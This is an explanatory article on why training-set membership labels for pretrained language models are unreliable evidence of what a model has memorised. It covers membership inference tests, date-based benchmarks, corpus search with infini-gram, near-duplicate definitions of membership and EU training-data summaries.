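# Why training-set membership labels for pretrained language models are noisy ground truth

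## What is a membership label, and what would it have to show to stand for memory?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are billions of numbers. Developers set the parameters mostly during pretraining, when an optimiser adjusts them to make each actual next token in an enormous collection of text more probable. A membership label marks a text as a member or non-member of a particular model's training data.

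Researchers first needed membership labels to test detectors of training data, which are useful for privacy audits, copyright disputes and checks on whether benchmark questions leaked into training. Lately some have also used the labels as a stand-in for memory. They reason that an answer that agrees with a document may have come from the model's parameters if the document was in the training data, and probably came from somewhere else if it was not. A label that is good for testing detectors can still be poor evidence about memory.

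### Pretraining, loss and the membership test

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) report in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that training usually makes about one pass over such a collection. Even in one pass, a model can be trained on the same sentence many times, because the web is full of copies and near-duplicates, which share most of their wording without being identical. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model family whose training data is public, says the developers cut their web pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by removing repeated text. They then deliberately repeated some high-quality material, with a ceiling of roughly four to seven passes over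 any one domain. Whether a text was in the data is therefore a separate question from the model's exposure to it, which here means how much of the text's wording or content the model was trained on, counting copies, near-duplicates and paraphrases.

Training lowers a quantity called loss, the model's average surprise per token. For a text x of T tokens,

loss(x) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

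where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower loss means an easier text. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, gives a feel for the unit: a loss lower by 0.4 makes the tokens about 1.5 times as probable on average.

Membership inference means guessing, from a model's behaviour or internals, whether a given text was in its training data. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace the idea to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that published statistics could reveal whether a particular person's genome was in the underlying database. Shokri and colleagues later applied the idea to machine learning. In the form that Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) use for language models in *OLMo-Detect*, a test computes a score s(x; M) for text x under model M and classifies x as a member if the score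 is at least a threshold λ. The simplest score is the negative loss, since training lowers the loss on training texts, and a text with unusually low loss might be one of them. However, a nursery rhyme or a legal boilerplate clause is easy to predict whether or not that copy was in the training data. Some tests therefore subtract the loss that a different model assigns to the same text, or divide by the text's compressed file size.

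Researchers use two numbers to measure how well a score works. The AUC is the chance that the score ranks a random member above a random non-member, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation. It averages over all members, so a detector that does very well on a few can still have a low AUC. For example, a detector that recognises one member in ten with certainty and guesses on the rest has an AUC of only 0.55. Researchers also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that only, say, 1% of non-members are wrongly labelled as members, then measure the share of members the detector catches. The detector in the example catches about 11%, against 1% for guessing. This rate often matters most in privacy work because a training method that reliably exposes even a small group of people leaks private information, as *Membership Inference Attacks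 on Sequence Models* (2025) explains. On pretraining data, most tests do poorly once members and non-members resemble each other. Duan and colleagues found AUCs below 0.6 in nearly every domain, and the best method in Shi and colleagues' newer comparison averaged 0.68.

### Two sources for one answer

A model in use can often draw on information outside its parameters. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes parametric memory, which training fixes in the weights, from contextual memory, which forms while the model processes its input. A memory-based answer (also called parametric) comes from the model's parameters, and a context-based answer comes from text in the prompt.

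Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, use a case involving Air Canada to illustrate why the difference matters. The airline's chatbot told a customer about a 90-day window for claiming a bereavement fare. No such rule existed, and the airline was held liable. If anyone had known whether the reply came from the airline's policy pages or from the model's parameters, they would have known whether to check it. Putting the right page in the prompt does not guarantee that the reply comes from that page. Augenstein (2026) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in pretraining.

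When the document in the prompt and the model's parameters disagree, the answer itself usually shows which one it came from. But if the document was also in the training data, the model can produce the same words from either source, and inspecting the output cannot distinguish them. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) names this problem and points out that it is common, because the collections that retrieval systems search often overlap with pretraining sources. Answering from memory becomes a problem when somebody revises the document and the model keeps giving the old version.

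This is why researchers want to look inside the model. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state or activation. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on these activations to predict a label. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. The simplest probe Brink and colleagues use computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w and b are fitted from examples, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

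Fitting a probe requires labeled examples, but nobody has a record of which past answers came from memory. Yu and colleagues trained their classifiers on membership labels instead. A probe will use anything in the activations that predicts its labels, so what it detects depends on what those labels track.

### Label, exposure, retention, use

Suppose a user asks when a certain road bridge opened. The retrieval system puts an encyclopedia paragraph about the bridge in the prompt, the paragraph gives 1931, and the model answers 1931. The paragraph is labelled a member of the training set. To conclude from that label that the model answered from memory, we would have to show that the model was exposed to the paragraph in training, that it still holds something from the paragraph in its parameters (retention), and that it used what it retained in this answer. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues,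 2026) describes a similar sequence, from training data through hidden states and token probabilities to output, but presents it as a conceptual framework and not a proven causal path. The three steps above are also a conceptual framework. Any step can fail for a paragraph labelled a member or hold for one labelled a non-member.

**From label to exposure.** The Olmo 3 developers started with a pool of 6.67 million encyclopedia documents, and 4.24 million of them reached the final training mix. Labelling the whole pool as members would be wrong for more than a third of it, counting only that source. The 4.24 million includes every document that contributed at least one token, so the bridge paragraph may have been in a part that training skipped. Labels can also mistake members for non-members. The encyclopedia source ends in March 2023, but the web crawl runs to the end of December 2024. A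 paragraph written in the summer of 2023 would look like a non-member based on the source's date, but any website that copied it in the following year could have carried it into training. A text can also be partially exposed without being copied in full. Researchers often measure this by n-gram overlap, the share of a text's sequences of n consecutive tokens that also occur in the training data. Duan and colleagues found that 32.5% of the sequences of length seven in held-out Wikipedia text were in the training set. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" because of this partial overlap.

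Brink and colleagues asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to name entities from Wikipedia passages without showing them the original passage. Wikipedia is part of many pretraining collections, but the models recalled only about half of the entities. They retained at least this much, since three prompt formats cannot cover every way of eliciting a fact, and Brink and colleagues themselves call the test a proxy. Conversely, a model can state what a passage says without having been trained on it. For example, it needs no article about a Brazilian town to say that people there speak Portuguese. It is hard to establish how often this happens. Ye and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model, the largest in its family, multiple-choice questions about events after the family's release, and it answered about 44% correctly. They had discarded every question that any of three models in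 the family answered correctly without the options, so much of that 44% presumably came from ruling out options and guessing.

Even if the model has retained the date 1931, it may have taken its answer from text in the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which models that could answer a question unaided dropped their trained answer in over 60% of cases when given a passage, even an irrelevant one. A model can also fail to produce a retained fact when it is given no document. Ye and colleagues report that rare facts were separable inside the model at 84% but appeared correctly in its answers only 54% of the time, though the gap narrows in larger models. Conversely, a model that retained nothing from the paragraph about the bridge may still answer from its parameters, giving the opening date of another bridge with the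 same name. A model can also rely partly on memory, which a yes-or-no label can't record. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) treats a final answer as a combination of recall and supplied text, and estimates how much each contributes at each step as the model generates an explanation.

Yu and colleagues concede most of this. In their main text, they describe membership as necessary but not sufficient for attributing an answer to a source, because it makes recall possible without guaranteeing it. In their appendix, they allow that a non-member document may resemble training text closely enough to trigger recall. If so, membership is not strictly necessary either, and provides only what they call "a probabilistic tilt".

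A little arithmetic shows how slight the tilt can be. Treat each stage as yes or no, and let each depend only on the stage before it. Then the difference that the label makes to the chance of a memory-based answer is the product of the differences at the three links. With invented but unremarkable figures:

| Link | If yes at the stage before | If no | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed, given the label | 95% | 35% | 0.60 |
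| Retained, given exposure | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Answered from memory, given retention | 40% | 10% | 0.30 |

The product is 0.072. Answers would come from memory about 24% of the time for members and about 17% for non-members. On these figures, even a probe that recovered the membership label perfectly would give very little information about where any given answer came from.

### Three faults

People often call all of this label noise, meaning disagreement between the recorded label and the property it is taken to represent. The term can mislead because the amount of noise depends on the property. Labels with no noise as a record of membership may have a great deal as a record of memory. It helps to separate three faults, because they need different checks.

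A label can be false because a paragraph marked as a member never reached the training mix, or because one marked as a non-member did. If the developers publish the training data, a search can catch many of these errors. Otherwise researchers have to guess from dates and sources, so Yu and colleagues say that their labels indicate likely exposure, "not verified inclusion".

A label can also be correct even though the model retained almost nothing of the text, and searching the training data can't reveal this. Nik Khah ran 747 sentences from six novels through two model families with public training data, so he could count exactly how often each sentence appeared in each family's data. If exposure leaves a trace, the family trained on more copies of a sentence should have a lower loss on it. The effect was very weak. At the 7-billion-parameter size, the rank correlation was −0.08 (−1 would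 be a perfect inverse relation), and copy counts accounted for under 1% of the variation in the loss difference. Hidden states may preserve more than loss reveals, but that would need separate evidence.

The remaining fault, which can arise even when every label is true and retention is excellent, is that the labels can coincide with some difference other than membership. If all the members are old articles and all the non-members are recent ones, a detector can score well by picking up the date. A systematic difference of this kind, whether in date, topic or style, is called distribution shift. Nik Khah demonstrates it on a small scale, with twelve famous lines as members. The loss test had an AUC of 0.83 when the non-members were copies of those lines with a word changed, and 0.94 when they were specially composed prose. With so few sentences the exact figures are imprecise, but the model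 and the members were the same both times, so nothing about memory had changed.

The usual check is a blind baseline, a classifier that predicts the membership label from the text alone, without using the language model. If it scores above 0.5, members and non-members differ in their text. Shi and colleagues ran a classifier that uses only which words occur, and it averaged 0.50 on their carefully matched sets. Because such a classifier ignores word order, this score rules out differences in vocabulary but not subtler ones.

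## How do researchers decide which texts a model was trained on?

Most developers keep their training data private, so researchers usually have to infer whether a text was in it from other facts, such as when the text was written or whether it comes from a source that nearly every developer uses. For a few model families, they can search the training data directly. Each method produces its own kind of false label, so anyone using a labelled dataset needs to know how the labels were made.

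### Labels from dates

The best-known date-based labels come from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023). Its benchmark, WikiMIA, consists of Wikipedia articles about events. The non-members are 394 articles that first appeared after 1 January 2023. The members are 394 articles drawn at random from much older pages, though the paper gives the cutoff as "before 2017" in one sentence and "pre-2016" in another. The team counted the old pages as members because models such as LLaMA, GPT-NeoX and OPT came out after 2017, and their developers included copies of Wikipedia in the training data.

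Shi, Ajith and colleagues call the non-members "guaranteed not to be present in the pretraining data". This is nearly right for a model whose developers stopped collecting text in 2022. But the two filters they describe check an article's category and the date its page was created, not when the event took place. An article written in 2023 about an older event could pass both, and other websites may have covered that event for years. Articles about new events can also contain background sentences copied from older articles.

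The member labels are less certain. A label is correct only if the developers used Wikipedia, the article survived their filtering, and its wording stayed the same. Editors may have rewritten an article from 2014 several times since, so the benchmark text may differ from the training text.

The same paper contains a set of book excerpts now distributed as BookMIA. Its members come from 50 books that earlier work by Chang and colleagues had found ChatGPT to have memorised, and its non-members come from 50 books first published in 2023. The set has 100 excerpts of 512 words from each book, or 10,000 in total. A copy of the dataset's description hosted by AlphaNeural limits its use to OpenAI models released before 2023.

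BookMIA's member labels are based on whether ChatGPT can reproduce parts of a book. If it can, the book was probably in its training data, so these labels are more likely to be correct than most. But the sample is biased, because any book in the data that ChatGPT had memorised too little to reproduce could not be selected. Good results on this sample show that a detector can recognise well-memorised books. Shi, Ajith and colleagues also ran the test on a version of GPT-3, so they applied labels from one OpenAI model to another.

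The team used the excerpts to set a detection threshold, then applied it to 100 copyrighted books from Books3, part of a larger public corpus called the Pile. For nearly 90% of those books, the detector classified more than half of the excerpts as GPT-3 training data. That may well be correct, but a threshold that separates well-memorized older books from books published in 2023 could partly be separating old prose from new, and every book in Books3 was published before 2023.

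### How date labels expire

Labels based on a text's date are valid only for some models. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) lists WikiMIA as applicable to models released between 2017 and 2023. Its successor, WikiMIA-24, has data up to March 2024. When Yi and Li ran their experiments, the oldest Gemini model that Google still offered had a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so its training data probably included the supposed non-members. Date-based labels are especially hard to use with commercial models because vendors withdraw the old versions that a benchmark was built for.

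Yi and Li therefore made WikiMIA-25, whose non-members describe events from March to September 2025. Its members are still from 2015 and 2016. The later dates make the non-members more trustworthy, but they also widen the gap between the newest member and the oldest non-member from about six years in the original to more than eight. This makes the comparison less fair because a detector has more differences in date to exploit.

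Three open-weight models from 2024 show how membership labels can expire. The WikiMIA paper appeared in October 2023, so its non-member pages must date from roughly the first ten months of that year.

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and its model card gives December 2023 as the cutoff for pretraining data. All 394 non-members date from before that cutoff, so their dates are no longer evidence that they were left out of the training data. Some may still be true non-members, since Meta could have filtered them out or never collected them, but nobody outside Meta can check. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama and Qwen among the families whose developers do not release the training data and records needed to verify labels.

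Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. The model's technical report gives the size of the training data but no cutoff date. Alibaba had time to collect the texts that WikiMIA labels as non-members, but we can't tell whether they are in the training data.

Mistral 7B v0.3 came out in May 2024, also without a stated cutoff. Its model card describes it as version 0.2 with a larger vocabulary, and the first Mistral 7B dates from September 2023, so much of its training data may be much older than the release. The training set could include a page from February 2023 but not one from September 2023, and the release date isn't enough to determine the cutoff.

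A model cannot have been trained on text written after its release, so researchers can safely use such text as non-members. For Qwen2.5, that means text from October 2024 onwards, and for Mistral 7B v0.3, text from June 2024 onwards. For Llama 3.1, researchers can use text from January 2024 onwards if they rely on Meta's stated cutoff. The text itself has to be new, because a website can publish an old paragraph under a new date.

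A detector can still score well on expired labels, but a good score is then a reason for suspicion. If a test separates WikiMIA's two halves well on Llama 3.1, for example, it could be picking up the age of the articles, since both halves may have been in the training data.

### Searching a published corpus

Some developers publish their training data, so researchers can search it for a given text. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, and the Allen Institute for AI has released the data for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

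Researchers usually use infini-gram, a tool built to count any sequence of tokens in a corpus of trillions (Liu, Min and colleagues, *Infini-gram*, 2024). Storing every sequence and its count in a table quickly becomes impractical. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, Liu and colleagues estimate that a table of five-token sequences alone would take 28 terabytes, and longer sequences would need far more.

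Infini-gram uses a suffix array instead. Take a corpus of six words, "the cat sat the cat ran". A suffix is the text from some starting word to the end. Sorting all six suffixes alphabetically gives:

| Starts at word | Suffix |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | cat ran |
| 2 | cat sat the cat ran |
| 6 | ran |
| 3 | sat the cat ran |
| 4 | the cat ran |
| 1 | the cat sat the cat ran |

The suffix array is the left-hand column. The suffixes are sorted, so all those that begin with "the cat" are together, like the words beginning with "br" in a dictionary. To count the phrase, the program finds the first and last of these suffixes. Here they are in the last two rows, so the count is two, and the left-hand column gives the places where the phrase occurs.

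Because the list is in order, the program can find each end of the block by repeatedly halving the list. For 1.4 trillion tokens, that takes about 40 halvings. The method works for a phrase of any length without storing anything extra. Liu and colleagues indexed a corpus of this size in about two days, using 10 terabytes of disk. The index returns a count in under 20 milliseconds.

Infini-gram's count is exact, but it includes only exact matches. Nik Khah, who used the tool to count sentences from novels, points out that a curly quotation mark instead of a straight one, or a line break in a different place, produces a different token sequence. The count excludes such copies, so it is a lower bound on the number of copies in the corpus.

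Longer texts make this worse, since a single difference anywhere breaks the match. Nik Khah took twelve passages from the middle of six famous novels and extended each one from 6 to 40 words. Most kept the same number of matches throughout, but a few lost about nine-tenths of their matches somewhere past 25 words, and one had none left by ten words. A paragraph of 140 words typically had no matches. The corpus certainly contained many copies of these novels, but a researcher who searched for whole paragraphs would label much of *Pride and Prejudice* as a non-member. Nik Khah used sentences of 10 to 16 words for this reason.

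Even at that length, 62 of the sentences he sampled from these novels had no exact match in OLMo 2's main pretraining corpus. He used them as non-members, but noted that the books themselves are in the corpus and that the search rules out only the exact string. Some of the 62 may well be present with different punctuation.

A count of zero can also result from a technical failure. An index that is offline or receives a badly formed query returns no result, and a poorly written program may record that as zero. Before each batch, Nik Khah searched for a phrase he knew was in the index, the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*, and discarded the batch if the count was zero.

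### Stages that the index leaves out

Developers now commonly train models in stages, so even a flawless search can miss some of the training data if it skips a stage. Shi and colleagues, the OLMo-Detect team, describe OLMo 2's pretraining data as mainly web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedia text. A shorter stage called mid-training reuses some of these sources and adds instruction data, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and a curated collection of mathematics. In post-training, the developers then use examples of good answers, comparisons between answers, and problems with checkable solutions.

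The public index that Nik Khah searched covers only the first stage of pretraining. All three OLMo 2 models he tested finished pretraining on a separate curated mix that is not in the index, so a maths problem with a count of zero may still have been in that mix. This is a serious omission when measuring exposure, because developers reserve the late stage for material they particularly want the model to learn from.

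Complete membership labels require the developer to publish all of the training data, and few developers have. Among the open model families they considered, Shi and colleagues found complete data for all three training stages only for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The first OLMo had no mid-training stage, and its developers post-trained only the 7-billion-parameter version. For OLMo-Detect, Shi and colleagues indexed the full training data for each model size themselves.

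Researchers can also label texts by their place in the training order. Developers sometimes save copies of a model, called checkpoints, partway through training. If they also publish the order in which they used the data, researchers can tell which texts came before a given checkpoint. Wang and colleagues took a Pythia checkpoint at step 97,000 of 143,000, just before the end of the first pass through the data. They labelled text used before that step as members and text due to come later as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups should differ only by chance.

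These labels are about as well founded as any, but they apply to a single checkpoint. Training continued for about one and a half passes over the data, so the finished model had also been trained on the supposed non-members, and every non-member label would be false for it. Searching the whole corpus would overstate the checkpoint's exposure, because it would count texts not yet used in training at that point.

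### Held-out text that was in the data after all

Machine-learning researchers normally split a dataset into a training part and a held-out part, and they can label the held-out texts as non-members. Those labels can be wrong, because the split covers only that dataset and the model may have trained on copies of the same texts from elsewhere on the web. When the held-out text is a benchmark or other test material, researchers call this contamination.

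Before running their experiments, Liu and colleagues removed training documents from the Pile that shared too many token sequences with the test material. Their model predicts the next token by finding the longest matching passage in the training data, so it would have scored well by copying from a duplicate of the test document. They admit that what counts as contamination is debatable, since an identical sentence might be an ordinary quotation.

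Whether a text counts as part of the training data depends heavily on how long a match has to be. After this cleaning, Liu and colleagues measured, for each token of the held-out text, how much of the text just before it also occurred in the training data. The median match was six tokens long, so a test for shared sequences of five or six tokens would flag practically any English document.

More recently, Shi and colleagues on the OLMo-Detect team looked for non-members for OLMo 2. They collected candidates from held-out data or from the parts of each source that the developers had not used, and rejected any that shared 20% or more of their 13-token sequences with the training data. No candidates passed from two sources, arXiv papers and a collection of mathematical proofs and code. The team kept 1,040 held-out problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. These shared an average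 of 6.65% of their 13-token sequences with the training data.

Failing the 20% test doesn't prove that the whole document was in the training data. Papers and code contain standard phrases and formatting that can produce matches between unrelated documents. Still, labelling the arXiv candidates as non-members because they came from outside the chosen training set would have meant relying on an assumption that did not hold for any of them.

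Invented text can fail as well. When Nik Khah searched for his altered versions of the twelve famous lines, two were already in the corpus, because other people had written those variants. Without the search, a sixth of his new non-members would have had false labels. (Whether a close paraphrase should count as a member is a separate problem.)

### Presuming that a source was included

Most widely used models don't have public training data that researchers can search, so researchers rely on which sources developers commonly use. Nearly every developer uses Wikipedia, so researchers treat Wikipedia articles as members of the training set. *MIA-Tuner* (2024) presents a method for adapting a model to detect its own pretraining data. It explicitly assumes that users can draw a small set of members and non-members from common corpora such as Wikipedia, using the model's release date to tell them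 apart.

Presuming membership is reasonable for a source as a whole but much weaker for a single document. The Olmo 3 figures showed that more than a third of an encyclopedia pool can drop out before training. The assumption also hides differences in exposure. Nik Khah's novels were in both the Pile and OLMo 2's corpus, but a sentence from the middle of *Moby-Dick* appeared about 100 times in OLMo 2's data and about 10 times in the Pile. A sentence from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared 5 times in OLMo 2's data and 14 times in the Pile. Across 747 sentences, the rank correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.15. A presumed label would have been correct in every case but would have given very little information about how often the text appeared in each model's training data.

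Developers could replace these presumptions with facts. California and the European Union now require summaries of training data, but Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that these summaries leave the practices and reasoning behind the data hidden. Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content.

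The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers must disclose about the data they used at every stage from pretraining to post-training. They must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets they used for that type of data. For text they collected from the web themselves, they must list the top 10% of domain names by volume, with a shorter list for small companies. They must also give the dates of collection, name their crawlers, and state whether they used licensed, user or AI-generated data.

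Much of what developers must disclose is coarse. They report the size of their text data by choosing one of three ranges, the largest being anything over 10 trillion tokens, where both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 would fall. They don't have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources. They need to name private datasets only if those are already publicly known, and for commercially licensed data they disclose only that they have a licence and what type of data it covers.

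Developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries up to 12 January 2026 and found five. In March, the same authors' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August. Later that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had stayed out of informal talks.

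By autumn many more summaries were available. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80, including those for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 5. It also lists 46 models that the lab believes need a summary but for which it could find none, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. The lab grades the summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. Small developers with open data did best, and Pleias, a French company, got the top grade for both. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

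Even a perfect summary could not show that a particular document was a member. For the encyclopedia paragraph about a road bridge, a developer might list Wikipedia's domain or name a public copy of Wikipedia among its datasets. That would show that the developer used text from Wikipedia, but filtering could still have removed the paragraph. According to the Commission's notice, developers need not disclose individual works, and the AI Office will not check whether specific content was used. The notice recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from a given domain, but this is voluntary, and an answer about a domain would not settle the paragraph's label. A domain's absence from the list is even weaker evidence, since the list leaves out nine domains in ten.

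Summaries are more useful for non-members. Each must include the latest month in which the developer collected data for any stage of training, and whether training on new data continues. If the developer reports this correctly and training has ended, text first written after that month cannot have been in the data. A researcher could then use that month instead of the release date and keep some non-members that the safer rule would exclude. This would help with Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B v0.3, which have no public cutoff. But developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries, and neither model is on the lab's list.

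## When does a text count as seen if its exact words were not in the training data?

Even with all of a model's training data and a perfect search tool, a researcher has to decide how closely a training text must match another text to count as the same one. A news agency's story may run on dozens of websites, each with its own headline and small cuts. If all but one of those versions are in the training data, the missing one is a non-member under exact matching, even though the model was trained on nearly all of its wording. Researchers define membership in several ways, so the same text can get opposite labels.

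### One sentence, several labels

Under the strictest definition, a text is a member only if the training data contains its exact token sequence. An infini-gram search checks for this.

Most definitions in use rely on some form of n-gram overlap, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). When checking for contamination, for example, OpenAI looked for shared 50-character strings for GPT-4, and Meta looked for shared eight-token sequences for Llama 3. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues count a text as seen if it shares even one n-gram with any training document. Other researchers require a minimum share of overlap, such as the OLMo-Detect team's 20% threshold for 13-token sequences.

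A third approach measures the distance to the nearest training sequence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, have the researcher choose a length, a measure of dissimilarity d and a tolerance ε. A sequence s of that length is then a member of the training data D if

d(y, s) ≤ ε for at least one sequence y in D.

The measure d could be the number of word changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. A tolerance of zero gives the exact definition again.

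The road bridge from earlier shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the document in the prompt contains this sentence:

> The bridge opened to traffic in May 1931 and carried trams across the river until the line closed in 1952.

The training data contains only this version:

> The bridge opened to vehicles in May 1931 and carried trams over the river until the line closed in 1952.

Treat each of the 20 words as a token, and suppose that nothing else in the training data resembles the sentence.

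| Rule for counting the sentence as a member | Result | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical sequence | No identical copy | Non-member |
| At least one shared 13-word sequence | 0 of 8 | Non-member |
| At least one shared 8-word sequence | 1 of 13 | Member |
| At least 20% of 8-word sequences shared | 8% | Non-member |
| At least 20% of 5-word sequences shared | 38% | Member |
| At most one changed word | 2 changes | Non-member |
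| At most two changed words | 2 changes | Member |

The training data is the same in every row, and a researcher could defend any of these rules.

Cooper and colleagues call exact membership brittle and argue for allowing some tolerance. They treat near-duplicates as members in practice, since the model has learned from the content despite any small differences. A text held out of training is then a non-member only if the training data also contains nothing within the tolerance, so a researcher has to search for near matches as well as exact ones.

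A looser matching rule also causes errors, because similar wording can carry different content. Suppose a sentence in the training data matches one in the document except that it has 1913 instead of 1931. A rule that allows a one-word difference would label the document's sentence a member. But if the user asked only for the date and the model answered 1931, it could not have learned that answer from the training sentence.

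Conversely, the training data might have contained "Trams used the crossing, inaugurated in spring 1931, for just over two decades", or a French translation of the original sentence. Either would have supplied the year, but the sentence in the prompt would be a non-member under every rule in the table.

### Removing a text and training again

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested the effect of removing a text from the training data according to one of these definitions. They pretrained four models from scratch, with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages.

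The team then deleted these passages from the training data. In the mildest version, they deleted a stretch of 50 tokens only if it was identical to one of the passages. In stricter versions, they deleted any stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a passage. For each version, they trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data and gave it the same 25-token openings.

After the exact deletion, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word. Even after the five-token deletion, they completed about 1%, or roughly 1,500 passages for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. The proportions changed little with model size.

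These percentages apply only to passages that a model had already reproduced. Such passages are more likely than most to exist in many versions, so we should not expect a model to complete 40% of arbitrary web text after that text is removed from its training data.

To find out where the completions came from, the team picked a few of the surviving passages at random and searched the training data for texts within 20 edits of them. They found near-duplicates for each one. Deleting exact matches had made these passages non-members but left most of their wording in the data.

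After stricter deletion, the passages that the model could still complete included fewer famous quotations and more patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having trained on that passage. A GPT-2 model that others had trained on different data also completed a larger share of these passages, which supports this explanation. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found no case where a model had reproduced distinctive text without either a near-duplicate in its training data or an obvious pattern to continue.

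Cooper and colleagues argue, against one possible reading of this study, that reciting a text is good evidence of having trained on it if the model is much more likely to produce that text than comparable text it never trained on. They tested OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia passages. It correctly produced the next 10 tokens for about 7.5% of training passages and about 1.8% of matched passages from outside the training data. Ordinary predictability could therefore explain roughly a quarter of the apparent recitations.

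The two papers disagree less than this exchange suggests. With a suitable tolerance, Cooper and colleagues would count the passages with near-duplicates as members, and a comparison with similar unseen patterns would account for the Roman numerals. But that comparison requires genuine non-members, so their method still has to define what a non-member is.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit the definition. They took texts too recent for the models' training data, such as a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In some, they replaced tokens with random ones at short intervals, so that no long run of the original survived. In others, they switched letters between upper and lower case, which changes the tokens completely but leaves the text readable. They then trained existing models a little further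 on only the damaged versions.

After training on the added data, many of these models could complete the original text, even though the data shared no n-gram of the chosen length with it. Larger models generally did better, but even the smallest, with half a billion parameters, reproduced its target text exactly after training on versions in which about half the tokens were random. A rule that assigns membership by distance from the training data would have to allow changes to about half the tokens to label that target a member.

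The team concludes that no way of comparing two texts will fully solve the problem. Making the damaged versions required the original, and the model received information about the original from the full set of them. A rule that compares a text with one training document at a time can't account for this.

### Which does a detector respond to, the text or its near-duplicates?

When a detector reports that a text was in the training data, it may be responding to near-duplicates. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, separated the two by training models under all four combinations:

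| | No near-duplicates in training | Near-duplicates in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Exact text absent** | Neither | Near-duplicates only |
| **Exact text present** | Exact text only | Both |

Membership tests usually compare texts in the "exact text only" cell with texts in the "neither" cell. On real web data, however, many texts whose exact words are absent from the training data have near-duplicates in it, so they belong in the top right-hand cell rather than under "neither".

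The main experiment used 256-token passages from CC-News, a collection of news articles. The team measured the similarity of two passages by dividing the number of five-token sequences they share by the number of distinct sequences across both. They selected 200 passages with natural near-duplicates, which exist mostly because news outlets republish each other's stories, and 100 controls with none. Nearly all 200 had a near-duplicate that scored at least 0.5.

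They then fine-tuned 128 copies of the pretrained model Pythia-2.8B, training each one further on a small collection of text. Only half the copies received the near-duplicates. For each copy, they decided at random whether to include each exact passage.

Their detector compared the tested model's loss on the last part of a passage with the losses of reference models known to have trained with or without that passage. None of the reference models had trained on near-duplicates of the passage. Each passage had its own threshold, set so that the detector should wrongly flag an absent passage only 1% of the time.

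When near-duplicates were in the training data, the detector flagged as members 99.70% of the passages whose exact text was absent. It also flagged nearly all the passages that were present, so its verdict gave no evidence of whether the exact text was in the data. A positive verdict was about 62 times as likely for a member as for a non-member without near-duplicates, but equally likely for both when near-duplicates were included.

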